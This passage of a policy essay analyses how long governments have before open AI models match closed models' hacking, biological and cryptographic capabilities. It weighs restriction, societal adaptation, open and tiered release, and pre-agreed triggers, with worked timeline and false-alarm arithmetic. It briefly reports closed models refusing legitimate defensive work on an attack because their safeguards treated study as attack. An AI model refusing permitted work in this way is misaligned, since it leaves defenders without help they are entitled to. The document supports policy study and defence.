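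This time officials learned of the discovery before the public did, and they acted before it was announced. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own move. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. According to The New York Times, the NSA also asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography. In their statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

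AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking. Counted from December 5, that lag would put an open model with the same ability between early April and early July 2027. A company that finished its move on June 30 would be almost three months late if the model arrived in early April, and a few days early if it arrived in early July. Even the two companies that made the discovery might therefore only just be ready.

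The comparison is rough and could be wrong in either direction. AISI counted from the release of a closed model, but these models are unreleased, so rivals cannot copy their answers, which should lengthen the wait. The wait could also be shorter, because attackers might not need an advanced model to exploit a mathematical weakness if somebody leaked the method or worked it out independently, and mathematicians everywhere now know that there is something to find.

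Everyone else will probably take longer than the two companies to move to cryptography that resists quantum computers. In 2022 the White House set a goal of moving federal systems by 2035, about eight years after the companies' new date. Some of the damage could also come later, because a spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them once it learns how to decrypt them.

### What would have happened otherwise

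It is hard to say what Glasswing, the June order or Z.ai's delay achieved, because there is no 2026 without them for comparison. If attackers made little use of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, it may be because the flaws were patched or because attackers did not know about them. Some of the 217 fixes would have happened anyway, since firms such as Aisle were searching the same programs with other models.

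The June order delayed GLM-5.3 by at most about 18 days, even if Z.ai depended entirely on copying Fable 5. Fable was on sale for three days before the shutdown and for six weeks between its return and the announcement of GLM-5.3. If Z.ai did not copy Fable at all, the order probably gained nothing. There is no such limit for Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Mythos Preview. General access might have let rivals copy the model and catch up before August, or it might not have changed when they caught up. Either way, it would have given attackers Mythos Preview itself four months sooner.

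The public record also understates what governments did. The House report has a classified annex, the White House tests are secret, and a spy agency that fixed its own networks in May would not have announced it. It is fair to criticise officials for warning the public late, but not to conclude that they did nothing with the time they had.

The dates are much firmer evidence than any guess about effects, but they cover only one skill in one year, and the runway for that skill ended partly by accident. Z.ai set out to make GLM-5.3 better at finding flaws, but the model's gains at building exploits exceeded what the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If those gains had been smaller, the runway might have lasted into 2027, and the same government measures would now look far more adequate.

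## What governments should do with a short runway

Governments can try to lengthen the runway, respond faster, or limit the damage if an open model with the next capability arrives before the defences are ready. People who write about AI policy rarely object to any of these aims, but they disagree about which ones are achievable and how much freedom and competition to give up for them.

### Restricting the spread of capabilities

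Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced AI much as they treat the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. They aim to keep it from terrorists and small rogue states by three main methods:

- Compute security means knowing where every high-end AI chip is. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and owners would report any resale. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down if smugglers had moved it abroad.
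- Information security protects model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't think companies can keep out a superpower's spies without years of effort and the loss of many foreign researchers.
- Safeguards include filters, training models to refuse dangerous requests, and identity checks that let a real virologist ask questions an anonymous user can't.

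None of these stops a company from publishing a model. Safeguards are reliable only while the developer controls access, and chip tracking won't stop a terrorist who downloads a finished model and rents a computer to run it. The most important proposal for the runway is a separate international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues single out biology because pathogens, unlike other weapons of mass destruction, can copy themselves.

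Any such restriction gets harder to enforce as the capability gets cheaper. At the rate Kembery quotes, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $6 million in two years and $100,000 in five. Toner thinks a serious attempt to restrict a capability permanently would fail and take away a good deal of people's freedom.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, add in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce material that inspectors can guard. They expect real enforcement would require governments to license models before release. They point out that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of those controls, and encryption now protects online banking. A licensing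 law could also be challenged in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway.

Foreign releases are a more immediate problem. Lambert points out that if the United States bans a model and China doesn't, an attacker can still easily use it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants much tighter controls on chips, agrees that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not help against misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses," as he wrote in a statement for Anthropic.

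Hendrycks and colleagues concede that restriction is not a permanent solution, but defend it as a way to gain time for other defences. They also think rivals can cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States did when it helped Russia secure nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet collapse. Toner has found that many supporters of restriction, when pressed, only want to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view. A delay of even one year would more than double most of the runways measured in 2026.

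The case for delay is therefore strongest in biology. Defences there take longest to build, and a pandemic would threaten China as much as anyone else, so an agreement with Beijing is at least conceivable. A similar agreement on hacking is much less likely, because capable open models are already available and governments want hacking tools for themselves.

### Preparing society

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, trace harm through a chain of events. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restriction works on the first two steps. Adaptation assumes that the capability will spread and works on the other three. For a cyberattack on a power grid or hospital, it might look like this:

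| Type of measure | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make the attack harder or riskier to attempt | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders; better detection of intruders |
| Defend | Stop the attack from succeeding | Using AI to find and patch flaws; sharing information about threats |
| Remedy | Limit the damage from a successful attack | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |

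Remedies are especially valuable when the runway is too short, because they help even after every other defence has failed. For example, a hospital with a week of backup power and a paper record system can keep running for that week, whichever flaw an attacker uses.

The police can help with avoidance. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the services that cybercriminals rent to one another. Bumblebee, a program for delivering malicious software, returned about five months after the police disrupted it. Two similar services came back, one within three months and the other within six. Each disruption therefore lasted about as long as a hacking runway, and the police can repeat these operations.

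Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating three steps: assess the risks, choose responses, and carry them out while measuring whether they work. A government that does this well will respond faster to every new capability. It can also act on a forecast. The American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, for example, funded work to harden infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to spread.

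Uren wants governments to prepare for everyone having a model as good as Mythos 5 on a home computer. He calls the effort to keep such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and would focus instead on securing government and private systems. He doubts that stronger safeguards would help much, because a criminal and a hired security tester can send a model the same request.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful, because defenders have faced something similar before. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, helped by money from the security industry and by defenders' better access to their own systems. Defenders fared worse on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. To ease the current transition,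 Kapoor and Narayanan want to extend AI-assisted security testing to schools, hospitals and power grids. In biology, they would focus on what an attacker needs besides information, such as materials, equipment and practical skill.

These measures may take too long. Toner grants that the buffer could be too short or the changes too hard, and that attacks could then do huge damage. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. A president can restrict an AI company with one order, so restriction is tempting even when it achieves less.

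Governments can do much of the preparation before a runway begins. A water company that took its control systems offline in 2024 was already better protected in 2026, whichever model attackers used. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restriction is brittle, since one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it and leave an unprepared society exposed. This is convincing for hacking, where each secured system helps a little, though less so for biology, where stockpiled masks and better ventilation can slow a pandemic but may not stop it. Preparing for biological threats needs the extra time that a delay would provide.

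### Releasing models openly

On July 24, 2026, more than 200 companies and other groups, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix flaws. They also think relying on a few closed models is risky, because a fault or break-in at one provider could affect everyone who depends on it.

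Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. Two of Anthropic's closed models had refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one.

Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* warns that a broad policy against open models could leave defenders less prepared. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the limits on access to Mythos excessive. The R Street Institute worries more about foreign competition and expects developers in Jakarta or Nairobi to choose Chinese models if Washington makes American ones unreliable.

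Publishing weights can't lengthen a runway, and the first open release with a given capability ends that runway. The case for openness therefore depends on how much it helps defenders respond. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported on July 27 that Amodei agreed with the letter about access and competition but rejected its claim that openness favours defenders. His main example was biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defences would take years.

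Hospitals and utilities have a similar problem with hacking, because attackers can use a new model the day it comes out, while defenders still have to test and install every fix. Even defenders with access to a good model can be slow to fix flaws, as happened under Project Glasswing.

Supporters of openness can argue that withholding a model mainly hurts defenders who aren't on the list of trusted partners, because skilled attackers will find a substitute anyway, as Commey's model allows. That is a good reason to widen the list but a weaker reason to publish the model, because publication also helps amateurs who would never have found a substitute.

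Separating models that introduce a new capability from models that match what people can already download resolves much of the disagreement. An American open model as good as GLM-5.3 at hacking would give defenders another tool without shortening the runway. Hedlin's proposal that the United States make safer open models a national priority fits well with this distinction.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies the antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after each model passed independent risk tests. The institute wants these models to beat the Chinese alternatives, but releasing one that was better at hacking would end the runway for that capability.

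Companies might avoid this by making a model better at most things but worse at hacking. Alibaba and Tencent have already released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking skills, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report. Someone could try to train those skills back in, so testers should try it before release.

### Releasing models by tiers

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants stricter release conditions for more capable models. In *Beyond the Binary*, it proposes that most models stay freely downloadable. For more dangerous ones, researchers would need approval to download the weights, much as they now do to get medical data from UK Biobank. Researchers could also use a model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment, without receiving the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

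The think tank would have government institutes such as AISI set the thresholds with experts in fields such as biosecurity and, where necessary, with intelligence agencies. A developer could then make a safety case, which is a specific claim backed by evidence and an argument connecting the two. The claim might be that a model gives novices no more help with pathogens than existing tools do. The evidence could be a trial with novices, and the argument would explain why the results should hold outside the laboratory. In its later *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, the think tank says thresholds should depend on a model's capability, the field and where people will use it, but it doesn't give numbers.

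DeepSeek introduced a tiered system of its own on December 3, 2026. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model needs one approval for DeepSeek's hosted service and another for open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Inc. Russia describes the conditions for publishing the weights:

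| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Standard checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk assessment and approval by an ethics committee; release may be in stages |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A documented safety margin; otherwise DeepSeek may delay the model, limit it or replace it |

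L2 matters most because the runway ends when a new open model beats every other open model. An L1 model gives attackers nothing new, and L3 would seldom apply because open models usually trail closed ones by months. The level assigned to a capability also changes as other companies release better models. Exploit building as good as Mythos Preview's would have been L3 in April 2026, but would probably be L2 by December because newer closed models are better, even though the skill is just as dangerous. For a fixed danger such as help with a pathogen, a fixed threshold would be safer.

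A bigger problem is that DeepSeek's rules bind only DeepSeek. *Beyond the Binary* describes a similar mismatch in 2025, when Anthropic said its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored better on general benchmarks. The Bulgarian report cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 3.6% of them, about 31, had published safety test results.

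The government of the country where a developer is based is best placed to enforce a tier, and for most leading open models that country is China. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability", and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance them. Beijing has since proposed new export controls. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads them as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. Meinhardt and Nong warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that state support for these models might not last.

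Other governments have weaker tools. The EU can restrict a model's sale in Europe, and the US can restrict chip exports. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only if they are applied at the right points in the process. Formal international standards would take too long, so a workable arrangement would probably have national institutes agree on common tests and each government impose binding rules on its own developers.

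Not every country would need to join such an arrangement at first, because only a few companies publish models near the frontier. It would give governments extra time until a company outside it published an equally capable model. That could be a month or a year, depending on who stayed out.

Approved downloads are the weakest part of the system. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama leaked a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. A tier that depends on hundreds of researchers keeping a file secret might add only days to the runway. A sandbox is much safer, but it works by keeping the model closed.

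### Acting on triggers agreed in advance

Governments could also save time by deciding in advance how to respond. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the idea, which Transformer summarises as a rule that if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place. X might be the ability to stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests six capabilities that might deserve such commitments.

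A government could use the same rule for its own defences, much as NTIA proposed in 2024. If ministers had already agreed on the response and the budget, officials could start work as soon as a closed model reached the threshold. This would save the time spent deciding, but testing and patching would take as long as before. The trigger also has to come early, because the runway may be over long before anyone proves that AI contributed to serious harm. *Proactive If-Then Safety Cases* contrasts triggers set ahead of the danger with reactive ones, such as proof that AI helped somebody make a bioweapon that did substantial harm.

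Suppose a government is worried about any model that can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 20 hours, about the length of AISI's main simulated attack. A closed model reaches that level on day 0, and an open model matches it on day 120. Testing takes 22 days, as it did for CAISI. Deciding takes 60 days, about as long as officials spent designing the White House tests, and patching takes 180 days.

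If each step waits for the one before, the defences are ready on day 262, 142 days late. If ministers have already decided what to do, the defences are ready on day 202, still 82 days late.

The government could also set the trigger lower, at tasks that take an expert 10 hours. Lyptus Research found that the length of the hacking tasks the best models can handle doubles about every 5.7 months. At that rate, a closed model would pass the 10-hour mark about 171 days before day 0, and the government could start then.

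| Plan | Defences ready | Open model arrives | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide after the test, trigger at 20 hours | Day 262 | Day 120 | −142 days |
| Decide in advance, trigger at 20 hours | Day 202 | Day 120 | −82 days |
| Decide in advance, trigger at 10 hours | Day 31 | Day 120 | +89 days |

In this example, the lower trigger gains almost three times as much time as deciding in advance, but only if progress is fairly smooth. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend for hacking, so a model like it could pass both marks on the same day. The government would then be 82 days late, as in the second row. To guard against such jumps, the government would also need developers to report dangerous results from their internal tests before release.

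### Marginal risk and false alarms

Officials need evidence that a capability is new before they act on it. The usual standard is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools, which NTIA applied to open models. Testers could measure it by giving similar groups of people the same task but different tools (the new model, the best existing open model or ordinary software) and comparing how often each group succeeds.

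Showing that a closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can is enough to justify starting defensive work, but to block an open release, a government should show that the model would add to what people can already download. The June order on Anthropic looks weak by either standard, since older and open models could already do what the report behind it described. *AI Openness* (2025), an OECD report, considers marginal benefits alongside marginal risks. Those benefits matter when a government is considering a block, because a block also denies the model to honest users.

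The standard can fail if each new model is compared with whatever is available when it is released. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticize OpenAI's 2025 decision to publish gpt-oss on these grounds, since it rested partly on how dangerous other available models already were. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises novices' success rate at a dangerous task by no more than 5 percentage points. Ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise the rate by 50 points. Comparing every model with what was available on one fixed date would reveal the total increase.

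For open models, the test also has to cover retraining by attackers, as OpenAI's did. AISI considers audits with full access to the model and careful choice of training data the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights.

Even good tests will produce false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose governments test 20 models a year, of which two are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, it will raise 1.8 correct alarms and 1.8 false ones a year, so half will be wrong. If two laboratories run independent tests of the same quality and both must raise the alarm, about nine in ten alarms will be right, but the chance of missing a dangerous model will rise from 10% to 19%. If the laboratories work at the same time, the second test causes no delay.

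The damage a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. If half of all alarms are false, a response is worth making only if it would prevent harm worth more than twice what the response costs when the danger is real. Urgent patching often passes that test, because the patches fix real flaws even if the model turns out to be harmless. Shutting down a model that millions of people use is much harder to justify. After several false alarms, companies might also start ignoring the warnings.

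A sensible plan would therefore start the less burdensome measures at the first warning and save the more burdensome ones for a confirmed result. At the 10-hour mark, agencies could speed up patching, disconnect old machines and rehearse for an attack. At the 20-hour mark, the government could ask developers to delay comparable open releases and give more defenders access to the best closed models. The plan should also specify what evidence would justify ending each measure.
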